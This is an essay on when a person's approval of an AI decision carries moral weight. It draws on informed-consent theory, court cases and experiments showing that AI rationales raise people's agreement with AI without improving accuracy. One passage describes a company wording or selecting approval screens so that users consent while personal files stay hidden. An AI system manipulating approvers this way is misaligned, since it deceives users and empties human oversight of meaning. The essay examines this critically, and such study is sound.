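# What Gives a Human Approval of an AI Decision Moral Weight

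## What a human approval is meant to do

Many organisations have an AI system propose a decision and a person approve it before it takes effect. The person may be a loan officer, a doctor, a civil servant or an ordinary user. Engineers and regulators often call this having a "human in the loop", and they generally assume that the person's approval adds something the system's output lacks. Whether it does depends on what the person knew at the time, what else they could have chosen, and whose interests the decision affected. Philosophers have studied a related problem for decades, mostly in medicine, where a patient's consent can make the difference between an operation and an assault. Much of their work, though not all of it, also applies to approvals of AI decisions.

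Two invented cases show the range of AI decisions that people approve. In one, a user asks an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on her computer without step-by-step instruction) to free up disk space. The agent lists 400 old files and requests permission to delete them, and she clicks yes. In the other, a hospital has more patients who need intensive care than it has beds for them. An AI system drafts a rule that ranks patients mainly by their chance of survival and, to a lesser extent, by how long they have waited. The director signs the rule, and the staff follow it from that evening.

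The user and the director are both approvers, people whose recorded yes is required before an AI decision takes effect. Their log entries might look the same, each with a name and a time, but the user decided what happened to her own property, while the director decided which strangers would get a bed.

### Three jobs for one signature

Someone who signs may be authorizing the decision, endorsing it or certifying it, and she can do any of these without the others.

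Authorizing an act means using a power one holds to make the act permissible when it otherwise would not be. For example, wiping a user's files without her permission would wrong her, and her approval removes that objection. Endorsing a decision means judging for oneself that it should stand, for reasons one accepts. Certifying a decision means stating that one has checked it to a required standard.

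A person who reluctantly approves a decision authorizes it without endorsing it. Suppose the user thinks the agent has listed the wrong files and would rather keep the old photographs among them, but she needs the space within the hour. If she clicks yes, the agent may delete the photographs. A colleague at the next desk can endorse the deletion without authorizing it. Even if he has better reasons than she does for thinking the files worthless, he can't give the agent permission to delete them, because they are not his. A hospital statistician can certify the bed rule even if she thinks it heartless, because she is confirming only that the software ranks patients as the document describes and that the survival estimates match the hospital's records.

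The three also go wrong in different ways. A certificate is a statement, so it can be false. A statistician who signs one without opening the file has said something untrue, even if the rule contains no errors. An authorization is an act, which can succeed or fail but can't be true or false. An endorsement is a judgement, which can be hasty, insincere or based on a mistake. So there is little point in asking whether a click was "meaningful" before knowing what it was for.

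This matters most for value choices, which are decisions that depend on what matters and how much, as well as on facts. The statistician can check the survival estimates against what later happens to the patients, but nobody can use later results to check whether waiting time should have counted for more. Somebody can still endorse the weight on waiting time, and somebody with the standing to do so can authorize its use.

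Bioethics already separates endorsement from authorization, though in different terms. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) ask separately whether an autonomous action must also be "authentic", meaning that the person reflectively accepts it. Their definition of informed consent doesn't require authenticity, so a patient can consent to chemotherapy even if she resents it and wishes she were the sort of person who would refuse it.

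### Consent as a normative power

Authorization is unusual among these functions because a person's say-so alone changes what other people may do. Philosophers call this capacity a normative power. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, describes such powers as capacities to create reasons by willing or say-so, and gives promising, consenting and forgiving as the standard examples. A boulder that falls onto a road gives a driver a reason to swerve, and a punch on the nose gives the puncher a reason to make amends, but neither is the exercise of a normative power. On Chang's account, a person who exercises one intends her willing itself to make something so. The user who clicks yes intends her yes to make the deletion permissible. If a cat had walked over the keyboard instead, the agent might have received the same signal, but nobody would have given permission.

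The best-known list of what consent changes comes from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996), who writes in *The Moral Magic of Consent* that consent turns a trespass into a dinner party, a battery into a handshake and a theft into a gift. Simons opens his own account, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, with the same list. A guest walks through the same door as a trespasser, but the owner has consented, and so has given up her right to keep the guest out that evening.

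Hurd distinguishes two effects of consent. It can make an otherwise wrong act right, or it can give someone a right to do something that remains wrong in some respect, which Hurd calls a "stained permission". Suppose the user's 400 files include the only scans of her grandmother's letters. The user's relatives may fairly think it wrong of her to destroy them, but if the scans are hers alone, deleting them violates nobody's rights. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, quote Joel Feinberg's similar point that self-rule must include a right to decide foolishly. An authorization is therefore weak evidence that a decision was good. A company is mistaken if it cites its users' approvals as proof that its agent chooses well, because users can authorize a decision without endorsing it.

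Writers on consent also disagree about whether it is a state of mind or requires outward behaviour. Hurd thinks it is a state of mind, so a person alters another's obligations just by having the right intention, though the law may have prudential reasons to require visible behaviour as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that medical practice seems to require some outward expression, which may be a signature or only a failure to protest when the nurse approaches with a syringe. The same entry adds that consent also depends on the patient's mind, since it requires comprehension and voluntariness. The dispute is perhaps less important for approvals of AI decisions than it looks, because under both views consent depends at least partly on what the approver had in mind. If Hurd is right, a click is only evidence of consent, and if consent needs outward behaviour,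 the click is one part of it.

*Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* rejects a common view of what consent is for, the "Gate Opener Model", on which consent serves the power-holder's interest in controlling whether others may act in certain ways. The paper considers this model too thin because the ways people secure control also shape their relationships with one another. The model seems adequate for a user and a file-deleting agent, but less adequate for a doctor and a patient. An approval screen between them may preserve the patient's control while removing the conversation.

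### Autonomous authorization and effective consent

Faden and Beauchamp also draw the distinction that best explains empty approvals. In their chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, they argue that people use "informed consent" with two very different meanings. It can mean an autonomous authorization, in which a patient intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free from control by others. It can also mean what they call effective consent, an approval that satisfies an institution's rules, whatever those rules are.

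Autonomous authorization and effective consent can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old whose twin sister Martie has only one kidney and urgently needs a transplant after a car accident. Carol has expected such a day for years, talks it through with the surgeons and with friends, and agrees to give a kidney. But her state doesn't let people consent to surgery until they are twenty-one, and her parents sue. Carol autonomously authorized the operation but did not give effective consent. The reverse can happen under a North Carolina statute that Faden and Beauchamp cite. It treats a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information in it, even when the actual patient did not. It also validates the consent of a patient whom nobody informed, provided that a reasonable person would have agreed. This second provision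 appeals to hypothetical consent, which raises problems of its own.

The difference between the two meanings has a lot to do with submission. A child who lets the school principal spank him submits to authority without authorizing the spanking. Faden and Beauchamp say patients often do much the same when they go along with a doctor's orders. Some health professionals even spoke of "consenting the patient", meaning getting a signature on a form. *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia entry by Beauchamp and Faden (1995), reports a 1982 survey by Louis Harris and Associates in which only 26 percent of American physicians said that informed consent had to do with a patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment. On a related question, only 9 percent mentioned the patient's making a choice or stating a preference. Most seem to have thought it meant giving the patient information. The survey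 also polled the American public. Faden and Beauchamp report that one of the most popular answers there was that patients agree to let the doctor do whatever he sees fit, while 21 percent said they didn't understand the term. The survey is old, but it shows that a profession can routinely follow a consent procedure while most of its members don't think of it as asking for permission.

In Faden and Beauchamp's analysis, a person who authorizes something takes on responsibility for it and transfers to someone else her authority to carry it out. She must understand that she is doing both, and intend it. Depending on the circumstances, the two people then share responsibility for the consequences, or the authorizer bears all of it, so long as the other person does the job without negligence. This part of the model fits AI agents badly because it assumes that the other person is a professional,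 such as a surgeon or a researcher, who can answer for careless work. It is not obvious that a program can do that, so the professional's share of responsibility must fall on the company that built or runs the agent, or stay with the user.

An authorization can be broad or narrow. A patient may autonomously leave every medical decision to her doctor, and a user may tell an agent to manage her disk without asking each time. But the limits of a broad permission can be unclear. In *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, Lillehammer gives the example of a student who asks to relieve him of "some" of his books. In formal logic "some" is compatible with "all", but his agreement does not let her take them all. People settle such cases by shared expectations about what a request covers. A user who approves "remove duplicates" has not approved the removal of a file that merely resembles another,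 and the designer of the approval screen has to work out what she could reasonably have taken the words to mean.

A genuine approval meets the conditions for the job it is meant to do, whether that is authorizing, endorsing or certifying, while a nominal sign-off is recorded but fails at least one of those conditions. This distinction resembles Faden and Beauchamp's, but they deal only with authorization, and only in medicine and research. The same signature can be genuine for one job and nominal for another. For example, if the hospital's director reads the bed rule closely and agrees with it but has no idea whether the software follows it, her approval may be genuine as an endorsement but nominal as a certification.

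An institution can decide what effects a click has under its rules, but that alone does not give the click moral weight. Chang points out that the rules of a practice create reasons only if something justifies the practice. Murderous thieves have a norm against informing on one another, but it gives nobody a genuine reason to keep silent. If a hospital's rule says that the director's signature brings a bed policy into force, the signature has moral weight only so far as the rule deserves respect, and a rule that accepts unread signatures deserves less respect.

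Some critics call informed consent a legal fiction, since the law treats anyone who has given a valid consent as having acted autonomously, whether she did or not. Faden and Beauchamp's distinction between effective consent and autonomous authorisation offers an answer, because the law can accept a consent as effective without claiming that it was autonomous. *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* argues that the two cannot be separated so cleanly, and if that is right, the charge of fiction returns. This objection has some force for AI approvals, because anyone who later reads "approved by the director" in a log will take it to mean that the director approved, not merely that somebody followed a procedure.

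Courts have had trouble with the same gap online. Wright (2018), in *Clicking Through Consent*, reports that many consumers click "I accept" without reading, often for good reason. He compares two American cases. In *Pratt v. Everalbum* (2017), the court found that an on-screen click-through process gave sufficient consent to spreading the plaintiff's name. In *Cohen v. Facebook* (2011), the court found the users' consent insufficient because the agreement was so broad and complex. Wright concludes that courts and legislatures should rely less on consent and look more directly at people's basic interests. That may be the right response for some AI decisions, because a rule against harmful deletions protects users better than an approval button when nobody will read the screen.

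Giving up on approval altogether would be too quick. Under Faden and Beauchamp's more moderate test, one set of consent rules is better than another, other things being equal, if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and accepts fewer approvals that are not autonomous. Requiring every approver to type out her reasons would catch some nominal sign-offs, but it would also delay people who had thought the matter through and were in a hurry. Faden and Beauchamp accept that cost and efficiency can justify rules looser than the ideal, but they put the burden of proof on whoever defends the looser rule. Lillehammer sees nothing intrinsically wrong with professionals wanting a signature to protect themselves against complaints, and he thinks that carers who had to absorb every patient's decisions would be overwhelmed. He objects to consent that amounts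 to "going through the motions" in a very unequal relationship with few acceptable alternatives.

### Which conditions come in degrees

Of Faden and Beauchamp's three conditions, intention is all or nothing, since a person either means to authorize or does not. Understanding and freedom from controlling influence come in degrees, so the definition requires a "substantial" amount of each. Nobody understands everything about an operation or decides free of every influence, so requiring either in full would make informed consent impossible. But Beauchamp and Faden think a test as weak as "the patient signed the form" would strip the term of moral significance. People have long disputed where to draw the line between these extremes and how much understanding consent needs.

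It is hard to say what an approver intends when she clicks mainly to make a dialog box go away. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, an unsigned set of notes, attributes to Raz the view that a person can consent while acting for some other purpose, provided she believes that the act will confer a right or impose a duty. Someone who enters a park past a notice of its rules consents to them even if she only wants to enjoy herself. By that standard, an impatient click can authorize an agent if the user believes that it lets the agent go ahead. The click probably would not satisfy Faden and Beauchamp, who require the user to intend the authorization itself. A user who mistakes the box for a notice about storage does not authorize the agent on either account.

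DeGrazia and Millum keep the three conditions and add a fourth, that the person decided, or could have decided, in the light of her own values. In their example of a loan, the lender acts intentionally if she means the money as a loan and not as a gift. She understands what she is doing if she grasps, among other things, that the borrower now owes the money back. She is free of controlling influence if nobody has coerced her and no compulsion drives her. The fourth condition requires that she could have refrained if she had concluded that she should not lend, though she need not actually have consulted her values. This condition helps identify a failure in approvals that the other three can miss, where an approver understands the decision, feels no pressure and clicks on purpose, but the system would have gone ahead without her approval.

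### Approving for oneself and approving for others

Under the consent model, a person can waive only her own claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the basic form of a consent transaction as one agent's agreeing to what another does *to her*, and DeGrazia and Millum ground the right to refuse treatment in a person's claim over her own body. If one of the 400 files in the user's folder is the only copy of a colleague's draft, her approval permits the agent to delete only the other 399, because only the colleague can waive his claim to the draft.

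The limit applies to what people want as well as to what they sign, because even a fully autonomous demand creates no claim on what is owed to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a patient may demand the next available organ voluntarily and after full reflection, and still have no right to it, because it is due to someone ahead of her on the list.

The hospital director is therefore not giving consent when she signs the bed rule, because she cannot waive the patients' own claims to fair treatment. She may have another kind of authority, from her office or from a law, as a guardian may have over a child, but then the moral weight of her approval depends on the source of that authority and on how well she uses it. Feinberg's right to decide foolishly covers a user who deletes her own photographs on a whim, but not a director who signs on a whim, because the director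 has a duty to the people on the list.

The user's approval and the director's still depend on some of the same facts: whether the approver understood what mattered about the thing she was approving, and whether she had enough time, alternatives, and the power to refuse. Nobody can take in 400 files or a page of statistical weights in ten seconds. On alternatives and the power to refuse, Lillehammer distinguishes asking for a person's opinion from giving her the chance to say no, and notes that some requests for consent are really invitations to have an opinion. If the hospital would have introduced the bed rule whatever the director answered, it was only asking for her opinion, even though it recorded her answer as an approval.

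## What the approver must understand

What an approver understands can differ from what is disclosed to her, because she may miss some of it or know more from other sources. If a file-deleting agent lists all 400 file names on the approval screen, the user may still take in only the first dozen. A hospital director given a ninety-page technical report on the bed rule may understand very little of it. But a user who scanned and named the files herself may understand the deletion perfectly from the words "delete the 2019 folder", though the agent has disclosed almost nothing. Institutions mostly regulate disclosure, probably because anyone can check later what a page contained, while it is much harder to check what its reader understood.

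### Three standards of disclosure

Medical law has three standards for how much a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires the doctor to disclose what doctors in that field customarily tell patients. The reasonable person standard requires disclosing what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to weigh. The individual standard, usually called subjective, requires disclosing what this particular patient would want to weigh, even if her concerns are unusual.

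In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a nineteen-year-old that an operation on his back carried about a one percent risk of paralysis. An American federal appeals court held that a doctor's duty to disclose depends on what the patient needs to know, regardless of what doctors customarily disclose. The UK Supreme Court moved partway towards a standard based on the individual patient in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). The claimant had diabetes, and her obstetrician had not mentioned a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would.

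The professional standard is a poor guide for AI agents, because their designers have had little time to settle on a custom, and an agent could meet the standard by following a bad one. If every agent on the market showed only a count of files, showing a count would be enough. A reasonable person would probably want to know what kinds of file were on the list and whether she could get them back. The individual standard would require the agent to single out the scans of the grandmother's letters. A common objection to this standard in medicine is that a surgeon who meets a patient twice can rarely tell what she cares about most. An agent that has handled a user's mail for a year may find the standard easier to meet, but what it knows about the user would also help a company word the request so that the user says yes.

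A doctor can meet any of the three standards even if the patient has understood nothing, so Faden and Beauchamp start with what the patient understands and work back to what the doctor should say.

### How much she has to grasp

Faden and Beauchamp hold that a person substantially understands an act if she grasps everything about it that is material to her, meaning everything she would think worth considering in her decision. A patient doesn't need to know who made the scalpel, but if she would want to weigh a small risk to her hearing, she must understand that risk, even if other patients wouldn't care about it.

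Many real patients fall short of this. Joseph Millum, who wrote the four-condition account of autonomy with DeGrazia, and Danielle Bromwich address the problem in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021). They start from studies of people in clinical trials, who often poorly understand the risks or don't realise that the treatment is experimental, even after researchers have told them. If valid consent requires people to understand everything researchers ought to tell them, much medical research has gone ahead without valid consent.

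Millum and Bromwich think the mistake is tying the requirement to disclose to the requirement to understand. A researcher must disclose information because withholding it would give him illegitimate control over the participant's decision. The participant must understand certain things because otherwise she would not be exercising her right to consent at all. To exercise it, she needs to know only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. A participant who was told about a risk but did not understand it can therefore consent validly, while one whose researcher hid the same risk may not have given valid consent, even though both are equally ignorant of it.

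This view fits the way most people use software, but much depends on the phrase "what she is consenting to". The user knows she is consenting to the deletion of 400 old files. Whether she knows she is consenting to the deletion of her grandmother's letters depends on how finely we describe the act, so the view needs a way to choose the description. It also needs to account for companies that disclose everything in forty pages of small type. Millum and Bromwich could reply that burying a fact is another way of controlling someone's decision.

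Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer focus on the dealings between the two parties rather than on the person who consents. Their *Preface to a Theory of Consent Transactions* (2010) argues that one person may act on another's consent if he has treated her fairly and responded reasonably to what she said or did. Suppose a surgeon explains an operation clearly, asks the patient to repeat the main points, and hears her do so. He acts permissibly even if she was secretly confused. Under this "fair transaction" view, a software company doesn't have to know what its users are thinking, but it must write honest screens and look into signs of confusion, such as thousands of users clicking yes within a second and then searching for an undo button.

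In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, James Stacey Taylor (2024) challenges an assumption that Faden and Beauchamp share with much of bioethics. This assumption, which he calls the Standard View, is that a decision is less autonomous if the person makes it in ignorance of a "deal-breaker", a fact that would have changed her mind. He illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Courtney agrees to store a pair of antique skis for Candace. She refuses on principle to store anything that once belonged to a dictator, and the skis were Stalin's. If Candace knows all this and keeps quiet, Courtney's decision is not fully her own. The Standard View implies that Courtney's autonomy suffers just as much if neither woman knows where the skis came from, because Courtney believes the same things in both cases.

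Taylor gives the example of Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knows raccoons only from cartoons, and thinks they are a few inches long. When he meets ordinary raccoons in America, he takes them for monsters and calls the police. He calls because of a false belief, but the belief is false because of how big raccoons are, and Taylor argues that facts about raccoons cannot settle whether Seamus directed himself. Deception is different, because the deceiver means to control the decision. A doctor who lies about a drug's sexual side effects so that a patient will take it has taken control of the patient's decision. If a lazy doctor instead hands over someone else's incomplete list of side effects, and doesn't care whether the patient takes the drug, the patient still makes his own decision.

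Taylor thinks ignorance can still invalidate consent, even though it doesn't reduce autonomy. Suppose a patient with a religious objection to cutting the skin agrees to a lung biopsy, believing that it involves only a tube down the throat. Her decision was autonomous, but she never consented to an incision. Taylor's explanation is that consent is conditional on the world being a certain way. But he doesn't think every unwelcome discovery invalidates consent. Someone who agrees to date Jill, unaware that Jack was available and would have been her first choice, has still consented to date Jill.

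On the other side, Sarah Buss argues that if I authorize myself to do one thing because I wrongly believe it is a way of avoiding another, then in an obvious sense I have not authorized what I actually do. Gerald Dworkin considers this the best reason for denying that a deceived person's decision is her own, and notes that it also applies to honest mistakes. Arnon Keren and Ori Lev take a middle position, on which false beliefs compromise autonomy but mere ignorance does not. Taylor also complains that the Standard View counts hardly anyone as autonomous, because the existence of a better option is itself a deal-breaker. A defender could avoid this by counting only deal-breakers about the act itself, as Taylor does for consent. The raccoon example is harder to answer, but self-government may be partly a relation between a person and the world, as knowledge is. If so, facts about raccoons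 would be relevant.

Dougherty disagrees with Taylor about the biopsy. In later work, he treats consent as a public act whose scope depends partly on outward behaviour. Taylor thinks this commits him to saying that the patient did consent, and replies that it confuses whether she consented with whether the doctor was to blame. The same objection could be made to Miller and Wertheimer, but they would probably accept it readily, since their question was whether the doctor may go ahead.

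Taylor's account is most useful for AI approvals because it considers why a fact was left out. If a language model carelessly left the letters out of its summary, the user's decision was still her own, but she did not consent to losing them. If the company instead tested several summaries and kept the one that got the most clicks, knowing that it hid personal files, she did not consent and the decision was not her own.

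### What ordinary people count as consent

Philosophers' intuitions about consent may not be widely shared. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (2022), Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Roseanna Sommers gave participants short stories about people who agreed to sex, medical procedures or a police search. They varied whether the person was able to decide autonomously and whether she used that ability. Participants were less likely to accept consent as valid when the person lacked the ability. Their judgement hardly changed when she had the ability but didn't use it, even if her decision was irrational and out of character.

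In an earlier article, *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers found that most laypeople think consent is compatible with fraud, across more than two dozen scenarios including surgery and contracts. This view is looser than Faden and Beauchamp's or Taylor's. Surveys can't show that it is correct, but they do suggest that a customer or juror is likely to think a competent adult who clicked yes without reading still agreed, because she could have read what she was approving.

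### One signature under five views

In another invented case, with invented figures, a singing teacher has early cancer of the larynx, and an AI system drafts her radiotherapy plan. It chooses the higher of two doses, which raises her chance of being alive in five years from 88 to 90 percent and her chance of permanent hoarseness from 20 to 45 percent. The consent screen gives the dose and all four percentages, but doesn't mention that the developers set the system to give survival far more weight than voice quality. She reads the word "radiotherapy", sees the better survival figure, misses the line about hoarseness and signs. She would have refused if she had noticed that line.

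She might have understood four things. The first is the act, a course of radiation at a given dose. The second is its likely effects. The third is how the system reasoned, for example which features of her scans led to its prediction. The fourth is the value trade-off built into the plan, which raises her chance of losing her voice by 25 percentage points in exchange for raising her chance of survival by two.

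On all four philosophical views, it would be a problem if she had thought she was booking a scan, so her understanding of the act matters on each. None requires her to understand how the system read the scans, unless she would have cared about that. The views differ on what she must understand about the effects and the trade-off.

| View | Likely effects | Built-in trade-off | Her signature |
|---|---|---|---|
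| Faden and Beauchamp | She must grasp those that matter to her | She must grasp it if it matters to her | Not an autonomous authorization |
| Millum and Bromwich | The hospital must disclose them | The hospital must disclose it if silence would improperly steer her | Valid, if the silence was innocent |
| Miller and Wertheimer | The hospital must explain them fairly | Depends on what fairness requires | The hospital may go ahead, if nobody had reason to suspect confusion |
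| Taylor | She must not be ignorant of a deal-breaker | She must know of it if it would make her refuse | Her own decision, but not consent |
| Demaree-Cotton and Sommers' participants | She must be able to understand them | She must be able to understand it | Probably valid |

The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. A hospital lawyer wants to know whether the staff may begin treatment, and Miller and Wertheimer address that question. When the singing teacher finds out, she will want to know whether she agreed to this, which Faden and Beauchamp or Taylor come closer to addressing. Her question is the one that bears on whether she genuinely authorized the treatment, though the staff may be blameless either way.

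Consent screens usually give the trade-off too little attention. Even if she had read all four percentages before signing, she might have taken the plan for a medical finding. Part of it was the developers' judgement about how much a voice is worth, which she was better placed to make. Under Faden and Beauchamp's test, the fact that the plan included this judgement is almost certainly material to her. On Taylor's view, it could be like the history of the skis, in that she would have refused the plan if she had known where it came from.

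### Knowing that a rule is right and understanding why

Theories of consent apply only by analogy to the hospital director who signs the bed rule, because she is not waiving her own claims. She may still be endorsing the rule, and endorsing a value choice seems to require a kind of understanding that those theories don't describe.

Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, because the friend gave no reasons and she looked for none.

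Hills treats understanding why as a set of abilities. A person who has it can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons for a given conclusion. She can also do both in a similar case that nobody has explained to her. This last ability is the hardest to fake. Eleanor could memorise and recite her friend's reasons, but she wouldn't be able to say whether they apply to oysters.

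Suppose the bed rule treats each day of waiting as equal to two percentage points in the chance of survival. The director can say that waiting counts so that people with middling chances are not passed over forever. Then a patient arrives after four days in another hospital's queue, and the software counts his wait from zero. If the director understands why waiting counts, she can work out whether those four days should count too, but if she has only memorized that explanation, she has to ask the system.

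Hills thinks this matters because people who understand can act well in new cases, justify themselves to others, and do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. The second reason applies most directly to the director. A man may ask her why his father didn't get a bed, and telling him that the system is very reliable wouldn't explain why.

An approver whose only reason for accepting a decision is that the AI is reliable does judge that the decision should stand, but she has endorsed letting the system choose rather than the particular rule it chose. If the system had given waiting time three times the weight, she would have approved that rule for the same reason. Letting the system choose may be a sensible policy, and people accept an engineer's figure for the thickness of a beam on much the same terms. Whether an AI's reliability could ever justify deferring to it about values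 is a separate question. Even if it could, a log that records "the director agreed with the weight on waiting time" would be wrong.

Understanding a value choice well enough to endorse it may be easier than understanding the software well enough to certify it. The weight given to waiting time can be stated in one sentence, and a director who knows no statistics could debate it at length, but she could not check the survival model even in a month.

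### Whether explanations help

Designers often try to improve approvals by having the system explain its recommendation. Most experiments on this measure how often people agree with the AI and how often they are right, rather than how well they understand it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues in which written stories about a model's reasoning greatly improved people's understanding of it without changing whether they agreed with its decisions.

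*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs contests for social ventures. In it, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to a global health contest. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI help, a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, or the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

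Screeners followed GPT-4 equally often with or without a rationale when it advised passing an entry or failing it on a measurable criterion. When it advised failing an entry on a subjective criterion, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. Experts were no more resistant than volunteers. This is worrying for value choices, because subjective criteria are the part of the task most like such choices. The mouse-tracking data were slightly more encouraging. When GPT-4 advised failing an entry on a measurable criterion, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale, perhaps because the rationale gave them something specific to check.

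*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version by the same team, covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI help were 19 percent more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, and the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. The working-paper abstract, as reposted by Ethical Psychology under the same title (2025), gives the figure as 19 percentage points. That roughly fits a summary by the technology firm Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which puts agreement at 54 percent without AI and about 75 percent with it.

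Pan, in *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem*, a blog post on human-in-the-loop review, adds that written rationales raised agreement by a further 5 points. Neither abstract gives that number, and Okoone reports about 75 percent agreement with or without a rationale, so the increase is best treated as unconfirmed. The effect on decision quality is better documented. Lane and colleagues found that AI recommendations improved on unaided screening, and that adding rationales made no further difference. According to the journalist Heather Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only bare recommendations improved decisions in the newest version of the paper, and rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have kept. The study covered one contest and one model, which is now old, and for subjective criteria a "better" decision only means one closer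 to what a few experts thought.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to the user. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested what happens when people see it. They recruited 752 people online to play hiring managers. For each candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. Some participants saw no reasoning, some saw a brief version and some saw a long one. In the first twenty rounds, everyone knew the candidate's scores for education and experience. In the next twenty, participants also had a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

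In those later rounds, participants agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent with brief reasoning and 81.7 percent with long reasoning. Those who read the reasoning also made less use of the extra score, which was important information the AI lacked. The score improved accuracy by 18.2 percent with no reasoning, 16.2 percent with brief reasoning and 15.0 percent with long reasoning.

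The singing teacher is in a similar position, because she knows how much she needs her voice and the system lacks that information. But the effects Chen and colleagues found are small, and their task was artificial. A formula generated the right answers, and participants earned 7.5 cents for each one. Chen and colleagues also report that in the first twenty rounds, when the AI had the same information as the participants, the added trust made people slightly more accurate. They caution that experts in real settings might behave differently.

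Marusich and colleagues found much the same with 320 people who predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Written explanations from GPT-4o made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and the people's accuracy didn't change.

Explanations help on some tasks but not others. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60 percent of the time. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5 percent, and those who also saw an AI explanation scored 72.5 percent. The explanation group corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5 percent for the other group. Each group had only 20 people. Explanations did not help with visual puzzles. In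 a staged version of the puzzle task with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer and then stayed level when they saw its explanation, while their confidence went up.

The difference probably arises because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check each step of the explanation. Background knowledge may also help a reader check an explanation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone cut laypeople's accuracy by 14.6 percent, and its answer with a written explanation cut it by 21.1 percent. Primary care doctors were better at resisting the bad explanations. Explanations didn't make the doctors more accurate than the answer alone did, but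 the doctors' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

Approvers' opinions of an explanation are weak evidence that it worked. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people AI rationales either as text or as diagrams of the argument. The diagrams made people better at judging when to trust the AI on verbal problems, even though people found them tiring and less satisfying than text. On visual problems, people preferred the diagrams but were worse at judging when to trust the AI.

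The approvers who most need an explanation may avoid it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI was penalising women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising advice, so the explanations did show them the value choice in the predictions. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations looked purely financial. A hospital that wants its director to understand what the bed rule trades away should therefore not put the explanation behind a link marked "details". It could put the sentence about waiting time directly above the signature.

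## How much time and attention an approval takes

Time matters because an approver needs it to read a proposal, check it and decide, and one who has too little must skip something. A director who has three seconds to sign, for example, will get little from a sentence about waiting time, however well placed it is. But time has no moral weight of its own. An approver who looks at a screen for ten minutes while thinking about something else has done no better than one who clicks at once.

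How much time and attention she needs depends on what her approval is for. Authorizing the deletion of a familiar folder may take only a glance at its name. Certifying the survival estimates mostly requires checking them, while endorsing the weight given to waiting time mostly requires thought.

A simple formula gives the largest number of cases that one person can approve in a day:

**cases per day = working seconds / (reading time + checking time + deciding time)**

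In an eight-hour day, an approver can get through 48 cases at ten minutes each, or 24,000 at 1.2 seconds each. Ten minutes is reasonable for a difficult medical case. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. They averaged 519 seconds a case with a language model's help and 565 seconds without it, a difference that may be due to chance. At those rates, a doctor could diagnose 50 to 55 cases a day. Approving someone else's diagnosis may be quicker than making one, but the approver still has to read the case.

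By the same formula, an employer who gives one person 2,000 cases in an eight-hour day has allowed 14.4 seconds for each, even if the training manual calls for careful review. If careful review takes longer than that, the employer shares responsibility for whatever the approver skips.

### The Cigna case

In March 2023 ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum. Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PxDx (procedure to diagnosis) to check each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which it considered a test or treatment necessary. Cigna paid the claims that matched and sent the rest to medical directors, doctors it employs to review claims. Former employees said that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one recalled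 that signing fifty took ten seconds.

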